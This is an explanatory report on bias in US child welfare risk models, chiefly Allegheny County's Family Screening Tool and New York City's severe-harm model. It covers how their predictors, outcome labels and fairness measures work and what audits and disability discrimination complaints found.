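# Sources of bias in child welfare algorithms: predictors, outcome labels and computational methods

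## How a child welfare case becomes a risk score

Public child welfare agencies receive reports of suspected child abuse and neglect, decide which to investigate, offer services to families and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to remove a child from the home. In the United States, some states run a single agency, while others leave the work to counties. Over the last decade, a few of these agencies have begun to use predictive risk models, which apply statistical methods to recorded data to estimate the probability of a later event for a child or family. A hotline worker might see this estimate as a number from 1 to 20 while deciding whether to send an investigator.

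People disagree sharply about these tools. In *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal office responsible for child welfare, argues that they are more accurate, more consistent and far less work than the questionnaires most American agencies still fill in by hand. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that a model built from an agency's past cases risks repeating whatever bias shaped those cases. Judging between these positions requires knowing how developers turn entries in a case file into a score: which facts about a family they give the model (the predictors), which recorded event they fit it to (the outcome label), and how they convert the result into something a worker can read.

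### From a report to a removal

Suppose that on July 1, 2013, a neighbor calls the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a mother often leaves her two children alone without food. The call is a referral, meaning a report of suspected abuse or neglect to a child welfare agency. This family is invented, but the early steps below follow the procedure in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Other states use different names and thresholds for broadly similar steps.

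The hotline worker records the allegation, the type of caller, and the names of everyone involved: the children, their parents, the alleged perpetrator and any other adults at the address. Pennsylvania law divides allegations into two classes. Child protective services (CPS) allegations, which made up 17% of the county's reports in 2015, involve abuse or severe neglect, and the county must begin investigating them within 24 hours. Nearly everything else, probably including the neighbor's worry about food and supervision, is a general protective services (GPS) referral, and hotline staff decide whether the county investigates it.

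A call screener and a supervisor make that choice together. They can screen the referral in, which opens an investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. They can also send someone to visit the family first, a step the county calls a field screen. In 2013 they had to do a field screen before closing a GPS report on a household with a child aged six or younger. The county has since narrowed this rule mainly to children aged three or younger and families with a fourth referral in two years and no earlier investigation. Staff screened out 52% of the 116,436 GPS referrals that the county recorded between April 2010 and May 2016.

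If call screeners refer a neighbor's call for investigation, a caseworker from one of the regional offices visits the home, interviews the family and decides whether maltreatment has occurred and whether more is likely. Maltreatment is "substantiated" if the agency finds that it occurred under its legal standard. Investigators differ in how much evidence they require, so substantiation is an unreliable record of what happened to a child. For General Protective Services (GPS) referrals, the county did not have a very meaningful definition of substantiation.

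The agency may then close the case or open it for services such as parenting classes, drug treatment or help with housing. Parents can accept services voluntarily, or a judge can order them. If caseworkers believe that the children are not safe at home, the agency asks a judge to order their removal to foster care or to relatives. In an emergency, it can take the children first and go to court within days. The agency records the date of each event in the case file.

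Among children in referrals from 2010 to 2014 that the county screened out, 53% were referred again within two years and 5% went into foster care. Among children in screened-in referrals, the figures were 45% and 13%. Removals could be more common in the screened-in group because screeners picked out the more dangerous homes, or because an investigation makes removal more likely by bringing in a caseworker to look at the family. The case file is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because almost every entry in it records what a caller or an official chose to do.

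### From case files to a probability

To build a model, developers rearrange old case files into a table. The Allegheny County team made one row for each child in each referral, so the neighbor's call yields two rows, and a child referred three times has three. The team treated all children in a household alike, whether or not staff had marked them as victims, because frontline workers said the marking was somewhat arbitrary.

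Most of the columns hold predictors, which describe what the county's databases contained on the day of the call. For the siblings, the team would count events over the 90, 180, 365 and 548 days before July 1, 2013. The team recorded both whether a person had a history and how extensive it was. For example, one column might show whether a parent had ever been in the county jail, and another how many days the parent had spent there. The team did this for the children, parents, alleged perpetrators and other adults, which produced more than 800 columns.

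Another column holds the outcome label, the recorded event that stands in for the harm people care about. Here the developers enter a 1 in the older sibling's row if the agency removed that child on or after the referral date and before July 1, 2015, and a 0 otherwise. A few invented rows show the arrangement.

| Child | Date of referral | Earlier referrals in 548 days | Parent ever in county jail | Removed within two years |
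|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older sibling | July 1, 2013 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Younger sibling | July 1, 2013 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Unrelated child | July 9, 2013 | 0 | No | 0 |

A 0 in the last column means only that no removal took place, so a child who suffered abuse that nobody noticed also has a 0.

Fitting the model means choosing a weight for each predictor so that the model's probabilities agree as closely as possible with the last column. In logistic regression, a common method, the model multiplies each predictor by its weight, adds the products to a constant, and converts the total, z, to a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In a made-up example, the constant is −3.2, and the weights are 0.4 for each earlier referral and 0.5 for a parent's time in jail. When a new referral arrives for a child with two earlier referrals and a parent who has been in jail, z is −3.2 + 0.8 + 0.5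 = −1.9, and the probability of removal is about 13%. A sibling with one earlier referral gets 9%. A child with nothing on file gets 4%, whether the family is safe or has merely never come to official attention.

The county's first model used probit regression, which works in much the same way but converts the total with a different curve. It drew on 76,964 rows from referrals between April 2010 and April 2014. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) described the second version in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. They started with 82,211 rows covering 46,507 children and kept the 45,801 rows in which staff had screened the child in, because they wanted to predict removal following an investigation. They used 70% of those rows to fit the model and 30% to test it. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and so pushes many of them to zero. Of 451 candidate predictors, 126 kept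 a nonzero weight.

Those weights measure associations, not causes. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services warned that even researchers could not interpret the first version's predictors one by one, since a fact closely tied to removal may have dropped out because it overlapped with another fact already in the model. A positive weight on a parent's time in jail therefore shows only that jail time and removal tended to occur together in this county's past records, given the other predictors, not that jail endangers children.

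### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The model behind these examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), and much of what researchers know about bias in such systems comes from it. Allegheny County asked for proposals in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology that included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. The county began using the tool in August 2016. This made Allegheny the first public child protection agency in the United States to use predictive risk modeling in hotline screening, according to *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a think-tank report in favor of such models.

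In an April 2024 summary of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said the tool was meant to help the county miss fewer children whose circumstances may lead to maltreatment, investigate fewer families where maltreatment is unlikely, and make screeners more consistent in how they use data. Screeners could already look up a family's history in the county's data warehouse, which links records from many public services, but they make more than 80 decisions a day and could not read everything. The county says that before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated nearly 50% of the lowest-risk referrals and closed about a quarter of the highest-risk ones without investigation. "Risk" here appears to mean the model's own score. If so, the comparison is weaker than it sounds, because any disagreement with the model counts as a screener's mistake.

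The AFST covers only GPS referrals because staff have no legal discretion over CPS ones. After the screener confirms who is in the household, the software collects their records, estimates each child's probability of removal within two years, and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. The scores are ranks, each covering 5% of the child-and-referral rows. A score of 20 puts a child in the 5% with the highest predicted probability of removal, but removal may still be unlikely. The screener sees only the highest score of any child in the referral.

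The county has changed the model several times. Version 1 ran from August 2016 to November 2018 and combined two models, one predicting removal among children staff had screened in and the other predicting a new referral among children they had screened out. The screener saw the higher of the two scores. Version 1 used records from child welfare, the county jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health services and public benefits, as well as census figures on poverty by ZIP code. Version 2 replaced it in December 2018 and predicts only removal. Vaithianathan and colleagues added birth records and the allegations in the current referral. They dropped public benefit records, which no longer matched the data behind the first version, and most of the behavioral health fields, because agencies had changed how they classified diagnoses.

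It is unclear which version of the tool the county is using in 2026. The county's 2024 summary plots scores from a Version 3 for July 2019 through December 2020. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but gives no version number. The county is most likely using Version 3 or a successor. The web page also describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". According to the 2024 summary, however, the model estimates the likelihood of a different event, a judge's order to remove the child, and the web page does not explain this.

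For most referrals, the screener sees the score marked on a horizontal bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20. In Version 2, if the score was above 17 and any child was aged 16 or younger, the software showed "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number and set the decision to screen in unless a supervisor overrode it in writing. About 24% of referrals met those conditions. If the score was below 11 and every child was aged 12 or older, the software recommended screening out, which applied to 4% of referrals. By 2024 the county had widened this low-risk rule to scores of 12 or below with every child aged seven or older, and supervisors were regularly overriding both defaults.

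The county withholds the score from everyone who handles the case after the decision to investigate, so that it cannot sway investigators' and caseworkers' findings or their decisions to open a case or seek a removal. The tool can therefore affect a family only through the decision to investigate. In *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) found that the AFST narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children, though two of the three researchers helped build the tool.

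### Where agencies use such models in 2026

Few agencies have followed Allegheny County. Brodsky lists Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania, and several Colorado counties, including Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer, all of which use models in hotline screening. Los Angeles County began a pilot in 2021 and has since extended it countywide, but its model helps supervisors oversee investigations already under way. Idaho uses a model statewide, at its central intake office and in supervising investigations. In December 2025, 21 state and local agencies sent representatives to an ACF meeting on the subject. StateScoop reported that only four of the states present (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania) had counties using the models, and that New York City also used them. Oregon's inclusion is doubtful because the state announced in 2022 that it would stop using its hotline model.

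The federal government now wants many more of these models. In May 2026 ACF (2026) offered $6 million for pilots, describing the models as a way both to keep low-risk families out of the system and to respond faster to high-risk ones. In August it awarded the money to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions to Advance Use of Predictive*, 2026). Each was to receive about $600,000 for a three-year project starting on September 30. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, some of the projects concern foster placements, the search for permanent homes or caseworkers' paperwork rather than the scoring of hotline calls.

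Federal officials have been less supportive of such tools in the past. The Justice Department was reportedly scrutinizing Allegheny County's tool in 2023, after the Associated Press raised questions about its bias and transparency (Route Fifty, *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*, 2026). The county replied that the evidence pointed to smaller racial disparities in screening and that staff made the final decisions.

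An older count, from 2021, still circulates and can mislead. Samant and colleagues found that agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered predictive tools, and that jurisdictions in at least 11 of those states were using them. They drew on news reports, developers' websites, public records requests, agencies' federal filings and a questionnaire answered by 47 ACLU affiliates. The count included tools unlike the AFST, such as a model that maps where maltreatment is most likely. It also included Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, a private company's tool for picking out open cases for review. Illinois had dropped that tool in 2017 because, according to one account, "it didn't seem to be predicting much". Alaska, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma dropped it too. Ohio and Oklahoma are now among the federal government's pilot sites.

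The same survey left out two tools that are far more common. Structured Decision Making (SDM) is a family of questionnaires that caseworkers fill in, with fixed weights for the answers. In 2021, 34 states and the District of Columbia were using it. The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), which rates a child's needs, was used in some form in all 50 states. Samant and colleagues excluded both because they rest mainly on clinical judgment and policy, but noted that both are still algorithms. A family in most of the country is thus much more likely to be assessed with a scored questionnaire than with a model like Allegheny's. These questionnaires can also be biased. For example, one Californian version includes a question about whether a caregiver has ever been arrested.

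### Three things "bias" can mean

Writers on child welfare algorithms use "bias" to mean at least three different faults, and a model can have any one without the others.

In its oldest statistical sense, bias is systematic error, meaning that estimates miss in a consistent direction. It becomes a matter of fairness when the size or direction of the error differs between groups, as when a model overstates the danger to children in poor families and understates it in rich ones. Bias can also refer to mistakes about individuals, since a model may be right on average for every group yet wrongly flag far more harmless families in one group than in another. People also call a system biased when its predictions are accurate but it treats groups unequally, for example because screeners respond more severely to a score of 18 when the family is Black, or because the agency responds to poverty by investigating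 families.

Three measures help distinguish these faults. Calibration means that the predicted probabilities match how often the recorded outcome occurs, so that about 20% of children given a probability of 20% have that outcome. The false positive rate is the share of children without the recorded outcome whom the model flags as high risk. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child with the outcome above a randomly chosen child without it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented figures below show how a model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. In this example, the model gives every child a probability of either 10% or 40%, and the agency flags those at 40%.

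| Group | Predicted probability | Children | Later removed | Not removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| A | 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| B | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 10% | 900 | 90 | 810 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, since 200 is 40% of 500 and 40 is 40% of 100, and the rows at 10% also match. But the false positive rates differ widely. In group A, the agency flags 300 of the 750 children who were not later removed, or 40%. In group B, it flags 60 of 870, or about 7%. A developer who cites calibration and a critic who cites false positives can therefore both be correct. The rates differ because removal is more common in group A (25% against 13%) and the model places far more of that group's children in the upper band.

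The AUC for these figures is 0.70 in group A and about 0.62 in group B, counting a tie as half a correct ranking. It depends only on the order in which the model ranks children, so halving every probability in the table would leave it unchanged, even though the model would then badly understate the rate of removal. For Version 2 of the AFST, Vaithianathan and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.760 overall, 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for other children. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, the model would rank the removed child higher about three times in four, and slightly less often among Black children. The margins of error around the two group figures just overlap, so chance may account for part of the gap. The team also acknowledged that the AUC published for Version 1, between 0.769 and 0.783, was too high because some children in the test data had siblings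 in the data used to fit the model, which made the test too easy.

All three measures compare the model's predictions with the recorded outcome, so they cannot detect errors in that outcome. Suppose that a quarter of the removals in group A involved children who had been in no danger, while every removal in group B was necessary. A predicted 40% chance of removal would then correspond to a 30% chance of danger in group A and a 40% chance in group B (leaving aside children in danger whom the agency never removed). The model would overstate the danger in group A by a third and still look perfectly calibrated against removals. Error in the outcome label that differs between groups of families is called label bias. Detecting it requires a measure of harm that does not come from the agency's own decisions.

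Suppose instead that every removal was necessary, so the predictions are as accurate as they look. An agency that uses a 40% threshold for investigation would still investigate half the children in group A and a tenth of those in group B. More data cannot resolve whether this is acceptable. Many people will accept the difference if it comes from real danger, because the investigations direct help to children who need it. Others will object that if the danger comes largely from poverty, an investigation is the wrong response, and a better model only helps the agency carry it out more efficiently.

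### What reviewers have found in the published models

The division of such a model into predictors, outcome and computational method comes from *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020). Saxena and colleagues searched five digital libraries (ACM, IEEE Xplore, Routledge, Elsevier and Springer) for terms such as "foster care" and "child protective services" together with terms such as "regression", "machine learning" and "actuarial", then followed up the citations in what they found. They included peer-reviewed works and agency reports of any date that discussed their methods, predictors and outcomes in technical detail.

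Fifty publications qualified for the review: 40 from social science venues, three from computer science venues and seven reports. The reviewers counted anything from a simple statistical model to a neural network as an algorithm, so the review covers the scored questionnaires that the ACLU left out, with seven papers on SDM and six on CANS. The first author coded the contents of every publication and resolved unclear cases by discussion with the coauthors.

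| What the reviewers coded | Publications out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Outcome: risk of future maltreatment | 28 |
| Outcome: recommended placement for a child | 15 |
| Method: generalized linear model | 28 |
| Method: supervised machine learning | 13 |
| Predictor: child's traumatic experiences | 30 |
| Predictor: biological parents' needs and risky behavior | 26 |
| Predictor: child's demographics | 20 |
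| Predictor: characteristics of the agency | 2 |
| Predictor: characteristics of the caseworker | 1 |

Generalized linear models include logistic and probit regression, so the AFST's methods are typical of the field. The two counts of 28 cover different sets of papers. Sixteen publications used a generalized linear model to predict the risk of maltreatment, and nine used supervised machine learning, in which the computer finds patterns in examples with known outcomes.

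The low counts near the bottom of the table matter most for bias. Saxena and colleagues point to research showing that caseworker turnover, caseloads and staff vacancies affect what happens to children, yet only two publications used agency characteristics, and both studied what makes a foster placement succeed. None of the 28 publications that predicted maltreatment used them, while 15 used the child's traumatic experiences and 15 used the parents' needs and behavior. If an overstretched office removes more children than a well-staffed one, a model without staffing data can account for the difference only through the families' characteristics.

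The counts show how many publications used each kind of predictor, but not how much weight it carried. Only 27 of the 50 publications described a system in actual use, and the other 23 described proposals. Because of this, and because the collection goes back to the 1980s, it shows fairly well what researchers have tried but is a poor guide to what agencies use today.

A more recent review, *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2024), examined whether researchers had looked for bias. It covers work from January 2010 to March 2020 that used algorithms to predict child welfare outcomes and either suggested a response or applied the model to real decisions. Only 15 articles qualified. Fewer than half considered ethics, equity or bias, or involved affected people in the design, and a third came from interdisciplinary teams. Articles that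 tested more algorithms and used larger samples reported better performance. Some of that may be real improvement, but testing many algorithms and reporting the best result also tends to raise the published figure. The reviewers found no agreed standard for dealing with bias and suggested a common protocol for reporting it. Their search period excludes the later studies of the AFST and the newer deployments.

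## Public agency records as predictors

Most of the data Allegheny County uses in the AFST comes from databases that public agencies keep for other purposes, such as running a jail or paying for mental health care. An entry depends both on what happened in a family and on whether a public agency was involved to record it. For example, the county can see that a mother was treated for depression at a publicly funded clinic, but if she sees a private therapist instead, it has no record and the model treats her like a mother who has never been ill.

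Agency records reflect both a family's circumstances and how agencies observe them, in proportions that vary by record. The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that analyzes data for human rights investigations, audited the AFST in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), which gives some of the county's definitions. The county counted a parent as having a jail record after any stay in the county jail, regardless of the charge or whether they were convicted. It counted a parent who had enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, as having been eligible for benefits, even if they never used the insurance. The jail variable therefore depends partly on where the police make arrests, and the benefits variable misses poor families who never applied.

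Past referrals depend on other people's decisions to call a hotline. In The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), Jasmine Mitchell, a mother in Brooklyn, says New York City investigated her twice and judged the allegations unfounded both times. She blames an ex-boyfriend for the first investigation and a disgruntled business partner for the second, and both investigations remain on file.

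Some entries are wrong. According to the ACLU, Colorado's benefits database has had systematic errors for decades, and at least one child welfare agency there uses it as a source for a tool similar to the AFST. An ethical review that Allegheny County commissioned in 2017 acknowledged that families may also have no way to opt out of such databases.

### How an accurate predictor can mislead

A public record can still predict danger. In an invented example, 1,000 families in a county rely on public clinics and 1,000 use private ones, and 200 parents in each group have severe depression. Children are in danger in 20% of the families with a severely depressed parent and in 5% of the rest, so each group contains 80 families with a child in danger. The model has treatment records for 150 of the depressed parents who rely on public clinics. It has records for only 20 of those who use private clinics,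 because those 20 used a public hospital at some point.

| Families | With a record | Of these, child in danger | Without a record | Of these, child in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use public clinics | 150 | 30 | 850 | 50 |
| Use private clinics | 20 | 4 | 980 | 76 |

If the record is its only predictor, the model assigns a 20% probability of danger to families who have one and about 7% (126 of 1,830) to families who do not. The 20% is correct for both public-clinic and private-clinic families, so a developer checking only families with a record would find nothing wrong. But if the county investigates everyone with a record, it will investigate 120 of the 920 public-clinic families whose children are safe (13%) and 16 of the 920 such private-clinic families (less than 2%). It will reach 30 of the 80 endangered children in the public-clinic group and 4 of the 80 in the private-clinic group.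 The model's average prediction is 8.9% for public-clinic families and 7.1% for private-clinic families, although the true rate is 8% in both groups.

Records of private care would correct this, but agencies generally cannot get them, and few families would want agencies to have them. An agency can at least avoid treating a missing record as evidence of safety.

Past referrals pose another problem because the agency creates some of these records itself. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a South American system that scores millions of children. Having a family member who had passed through the child protection agency made a high-risk prediction almost nine times more likely. The auditors accepted that this pattern might reflect real danger passing from one generation to the next, but they also described a loop in which one child's contact with the agency, justified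 or not, brings in the whole family. The ninefold difference cannot show how much each explanation contributes. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell.

### What the Allegheny audit measured

For the audit, Allegheny County gave the ACLU and HRDAG de-identified records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables for each child in each referral. The data were nearly the same as those the developers had used to build Version 2, with a few thousand extra rows and a small number missing. The county also supplied the weights for several versions of the model, including the one running in July 2021. That version was a lightly updated Version 2, which the auditors call V2.1. The auditors had no training data for Versions 1 and 3, so nearly all their results concern V2.1. They asked the county to comment on the paper in January and February 2023, but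 it did not respond.

The auditors looked closely at what the developers called "ever in" variables, which record whether anyone in a referral has ever had an entry in a given database, however long ago and for whatever reason. The table shows how many referrals had at least one such entry.

| Someone in the referral has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| In the juvenile probation system | 27% | 9% |
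| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Black households made up 69% of households with a juvenile probation record, but the percentages in the table imply that they made up only about 43% of referrals. Among children the county had marked as alleged victims, Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to be or have been on juvenile probation.

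Like the county, the auditors counted a household as Black if the data listed at least one person in the referral as Black. This definition probably inflates the gaps, because a referral that lists more people is more likely to include both a Black person and someone with a record. It does not explain all of the difference, since the auditors still found more contact with these systems among Black households after accounting for the number of people.

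Since 97% of Black households have an entry in the benefits records, having one barely helps predict whether a Black household's children are in danger. A positive weight on the variable would still raise the scores of nearly all Black households relative to the fifth of other households that have no entry. The developers had already dropped at least some of the benefits variables from Version 2, so these figures are a better description of the county's records than of V2.1's scores.

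An "ever in" variable is also permanent. A father who spent a weekend in jail at 19 has the same entry at 40, and nothing he does as a parent can change it. Other variables in the model, such as those that count only recent events, can reduce its effect but do not remove it.

To find out what such data contributed, the auditors refitted the model without it, using the developers' procedure. The full model had an AUC of 0.739. Removing either the juvenile probation variables or the "ever in" variables lowered it to 0.737, so each smaller model would correctly rank about two fewer pairs of children in every 1,000. Removing the juvenile probation, behavioral health and "ever in" variables together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

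The effect on families was larger. Without the juvenile probation data, the share of affected families whom the model labeled high risk fell by more than 10%. The overall racial gap shrank less. Among referrals listing five or more people, the county's high-risk rule would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. After the auditors removed the "ever in" variables, the gap was still 15.6 points. Some of the remaining gap comes from the tool's use of the highest score in each household, but the other variables evidently still contained much of the information in the deleted ones.

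### Records of mental health care and disability

V2.1 gave weight to three variables from the county's behavioral health data, which cover mental health and addiction services. Two record whether the child marked as the victim and the alleged perpetrator, respectively, have any history in that database. The third counts the days since a parent with such a history last used the services. Versions 1 and 3 also include recorded diagnoses, some of which have counted as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Eligibility for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for people with little money who are disabled or old, can also stand in for disability.

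The ACLU and HRDAG looked for individuals who matched on every variable in the model except whether the alleged perpetrator had any behavioral health history. They found several such matches in the training data and in the live data from early 2021. Scores were 0 to 3 points higher when the alleged perpetrator had such a history. The effect varies because the scores are ranks, so the same change in probability may move one child past several cutoffs and another past none. Three points would raise a family's score from 15 to 18, which is enough for the High-Risk Protocol if a child is under 16.

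These matches isolate how the record affects the model's score. The auditors found only a few of them, so the range of 0 to 3 points is not an average effect for all families. The matches also do not show whether children in the families with a record were in greater danger. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* concludes only that the tool could be discriminating against parents with disabilities, although its title describes the bias as confirmed.

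Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, defends the use of such data. In the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* (2023), she said that every child welfare risk assessment she knew of, computerized or manual, treated parents' mental health and substance use as important. Robyn Powell, a law professor who studies the rights of disabled parents, argued in the same article that the disabilities act forbids public bodies to use screening criteria that point to people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein is probably right that the practice is normal, and a parent's untreated psychosis or addiction can plainly endanger a child, but the AFST's variable shows only that a person has used public services, possibly years ago and possibly with success. The retrained model had a very similar AUC without any of the behavioral health data,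 so the developers would need other evidence that these variables help find children in danger.

The Justice Department's scrutiny of the AFST concerned the same question. Several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in the fall of 2022. In January 2023, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette carried an Associated Press report, *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny*, that federal civil rights attorneys were looking into possible discrimination against disabled families. Robin Frank, a lawyer who had filed or helped with complaints for three families, told the ABA Journal that the department opened a formal investigation that February. The department would not comment. The county's spokesman declined to answer reporters' questions about the status of the inquiry and the ACLU's criticisms, according to Youth Today. It is unclear whether the department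 ever reached a conclusion.

One of the three families has become the best-known example of the alleged harm. Andrew and Lauren Hackney lost custody of their baby daughter in November 2021 after she was hospitalized with dehydration. Frank said that a caseworker told them "the machine" had labeled them high risk, which is hard to reconcile with the county's policy of hiding the score from caseworkers. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) described their later disability discrimination lawsuit and did not mention the tool. According to the lawsuit, the original hotline report said that both parents had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed feeding. A screener would therefore have known about the disabilities without any database. The case may show discrimination by the agency, but it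 is weak evidence about what the AFST added.

### Why deleting race does not delete its influence

Leaving race out of a model does not make its predictions independent of race, because other variables act as proxies. A proxy is a recorded fact that stands in for something the developers did not record or deliberately left out.

In a hypothetical city, the child welfare agency has files on 1,000 Black families and 1,000 white families. Of the Black families, 800 live in the North district and 200 in the South. Of the white families, 200 live in the North and 800 in the South. Children are equally safe in both groups, but the agency has removed children from 20% of the Black families and 10% of the white families in both districts.

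A model that includes race will predict a 20% chance of removal for every Black family and 10% for every white family. If the developers replace race with district, the model will use each district's average. In the North, the agency has removed children from 160 Black families and 20 white families, or 18% of the 1,000 families who live there. In the South, the figure is 12%. The average prediction is 16.8% for Black families (80% of them at 18% and 20% at 12%) and 13.2% for white families. If the developers add another record that 80% of Black families and 20% of white families have in both districts, the gap between these averages will widen.

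| Predictors in the model | Average prediction, Black families | Average prediction, white families | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| District | 16.8% | 13.2% | 3.6 |
| District and one other record | 17.65% | 12.35% | 5.3 |

In this example, the fraction of the original gap that remains equals the square of the correlation between race and district. The correlation is 0.6, so 36% of the gap remains. With several proxies, the fraction equals the share of the variation in race that they jointly explain. The two proxies in the last row explain 53%, and the share can approach 100% as developers add more variables, even if none of them is strongly correlated with race on its own.

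Deleting race also changes whom the error affects. The prediction for White families in the North rises from 10% to 18% because their neighbors are Black and the agency used to treat Black families more harshly. The calculation would be the same if Black children in this city really had been in more danger. In that case, the remaining gap would partly reflect a real difference in danger, but the predictions would still attribute that danger to people based on where they live.

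One response is to delete the proxies as well. The Allegheny results suggest that this is hard, since nine-tenths of the gap in large referrals remained after the auditors removed the "ever in" variables. Almost every variable in a child welfare database correlates with race to some degree, because race in the United States is correlated with income, neighborhood and contact with the police.

### New York City's severe-harm model

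New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has said that its model contains proxies for race. According to Just Tech, a Social Science Research Council program on technology and society, ACS developed the model in-house after the deaths of two children, with help from academics at New York University and the City University of New York. ACS began using the model in May 2018.

The ACS model has a different purpose from the AFST. On the tenth day of an investigation, it estimates each child's probability of being the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months, an outcome ACS calls "severe harm". ACS ranks open investigations by their highest-scoring child, and a quality assurance unit reviews about 3,000 of the roughly 50,000 investigations each year, starting from the top. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score.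 A review can still affect the family, because a senior specialist may direct the investigators to interview more relatives, call the child's teachers or consult the agency's lawyers.

The Markup obtained the agency's internal technical audit through a public records request and found that the model used 279 variables. They include:

- the family's borough, zoning area and community district (a local administrative area);
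- the mother's age, and the number and ages of the child's siblings;
- the physical and mental health of the child's caretaker;
- earlier dealings with ACS, including past injuries to a child;
- the number of hotline calls about the child and their length in minutes.

Defector, a news and culture website, reported in 2026 that the variables also include whether a parent was abused as a child and several judgments by caseworkers about the home and the family's finances. Earlier involvement with ACS counts even if the agency found no maltreatment.

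Unlike Allegheny's model, New York's does not use jail or benefits records. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a disclosure required by city law, states that the model uses only ACS administrative data. This spares families some of the exposure that the ACLU criticized in Allegheny, but the agency's own files are not neutral either. According to The Markup, people report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, so Black families will tend to have more earlier calls and investigations for the model to count. Jenna Lauter of the New York Civil Liberties Union said that ACS has offices in some neighborhoods and not in others, and that closer surveillance of an area produces more data about the people in it.

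Karlena Hamblin's history shows how such entries accumulate. She grew up in foster care, became a mother soon after leaving, and checked herself into a psychiatric ward with what she describes as postpartum depression. ACS placed her son in foster care in 2017, before the model existed, and was monitoring her again during a later pregnancy. The agency's files would include her childhood, her son's case, her mental health and her address in Brownsville, one of the city's poorest neighborhoods. She does not know whether the model has flagged her, because ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when it flags a case.

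Accounts of the training data conflict. The Markup reported that ACS built the model on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm. This presumably means all investigations from those years, since a model also needs cases without severe harm for comparison. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024) gives the training period as April 2014 to April 2016, with about 142,000 observations. The internal audit may describe an earlier version of the model.

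The dispute is now mainly of historical interest because ACS retrained the model in 2025 to account for changes in policy and practice. It used investigations closed between 2012 and 2022, with about 815,000 observations to fit the model and 205,000 to test it. The agency also began using the model to score families on a newer track called CARES. The retraining addresses the complaint that the model relied on decade-old cases, but not Lauter's complaint, because the new cases also came to ACS through the hotline.

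In its internal audit, ACS described geography as a partial proxy for race and acknowledged that the training data probably contained at least "some implicit and systemic biases", because it investigates some groups of families at disproportionate rates. ACS warned that biased proxies could harm families and misdirect resources. Defector reported that the audit also found substantial variation between racial and ethnic groups, which ACS attributed partly to these biases and partly to genuine differences.

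The agency also acknowledged that its predictions about the highest-risk cases were more likely to be wrong than right. In a hypothetical case where 5% of all children in investigations later suffered severe harm, and 30% of those the model flagged did, seven in ten flags would be mistaken, but reviewers would still find such children at six times the average rate. That may be good enough for choosing which files to reread, but it would be a poor basis for telling a judge that a particular parent is dangerous.

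ACS's internal audit concluded that the model predicted severe harm in past cases better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. Marisa Kaufman, an ACS spokesperson, told The Markup that no predictive tool was entirely free from bias. She said that ACS combined current and past data to avoid relying on historical patterns, and checked whether the model performed similarly for every racial group and made similar predictions for children with similar histories. She added that staff make all decisions about families and that few cases end in removal.

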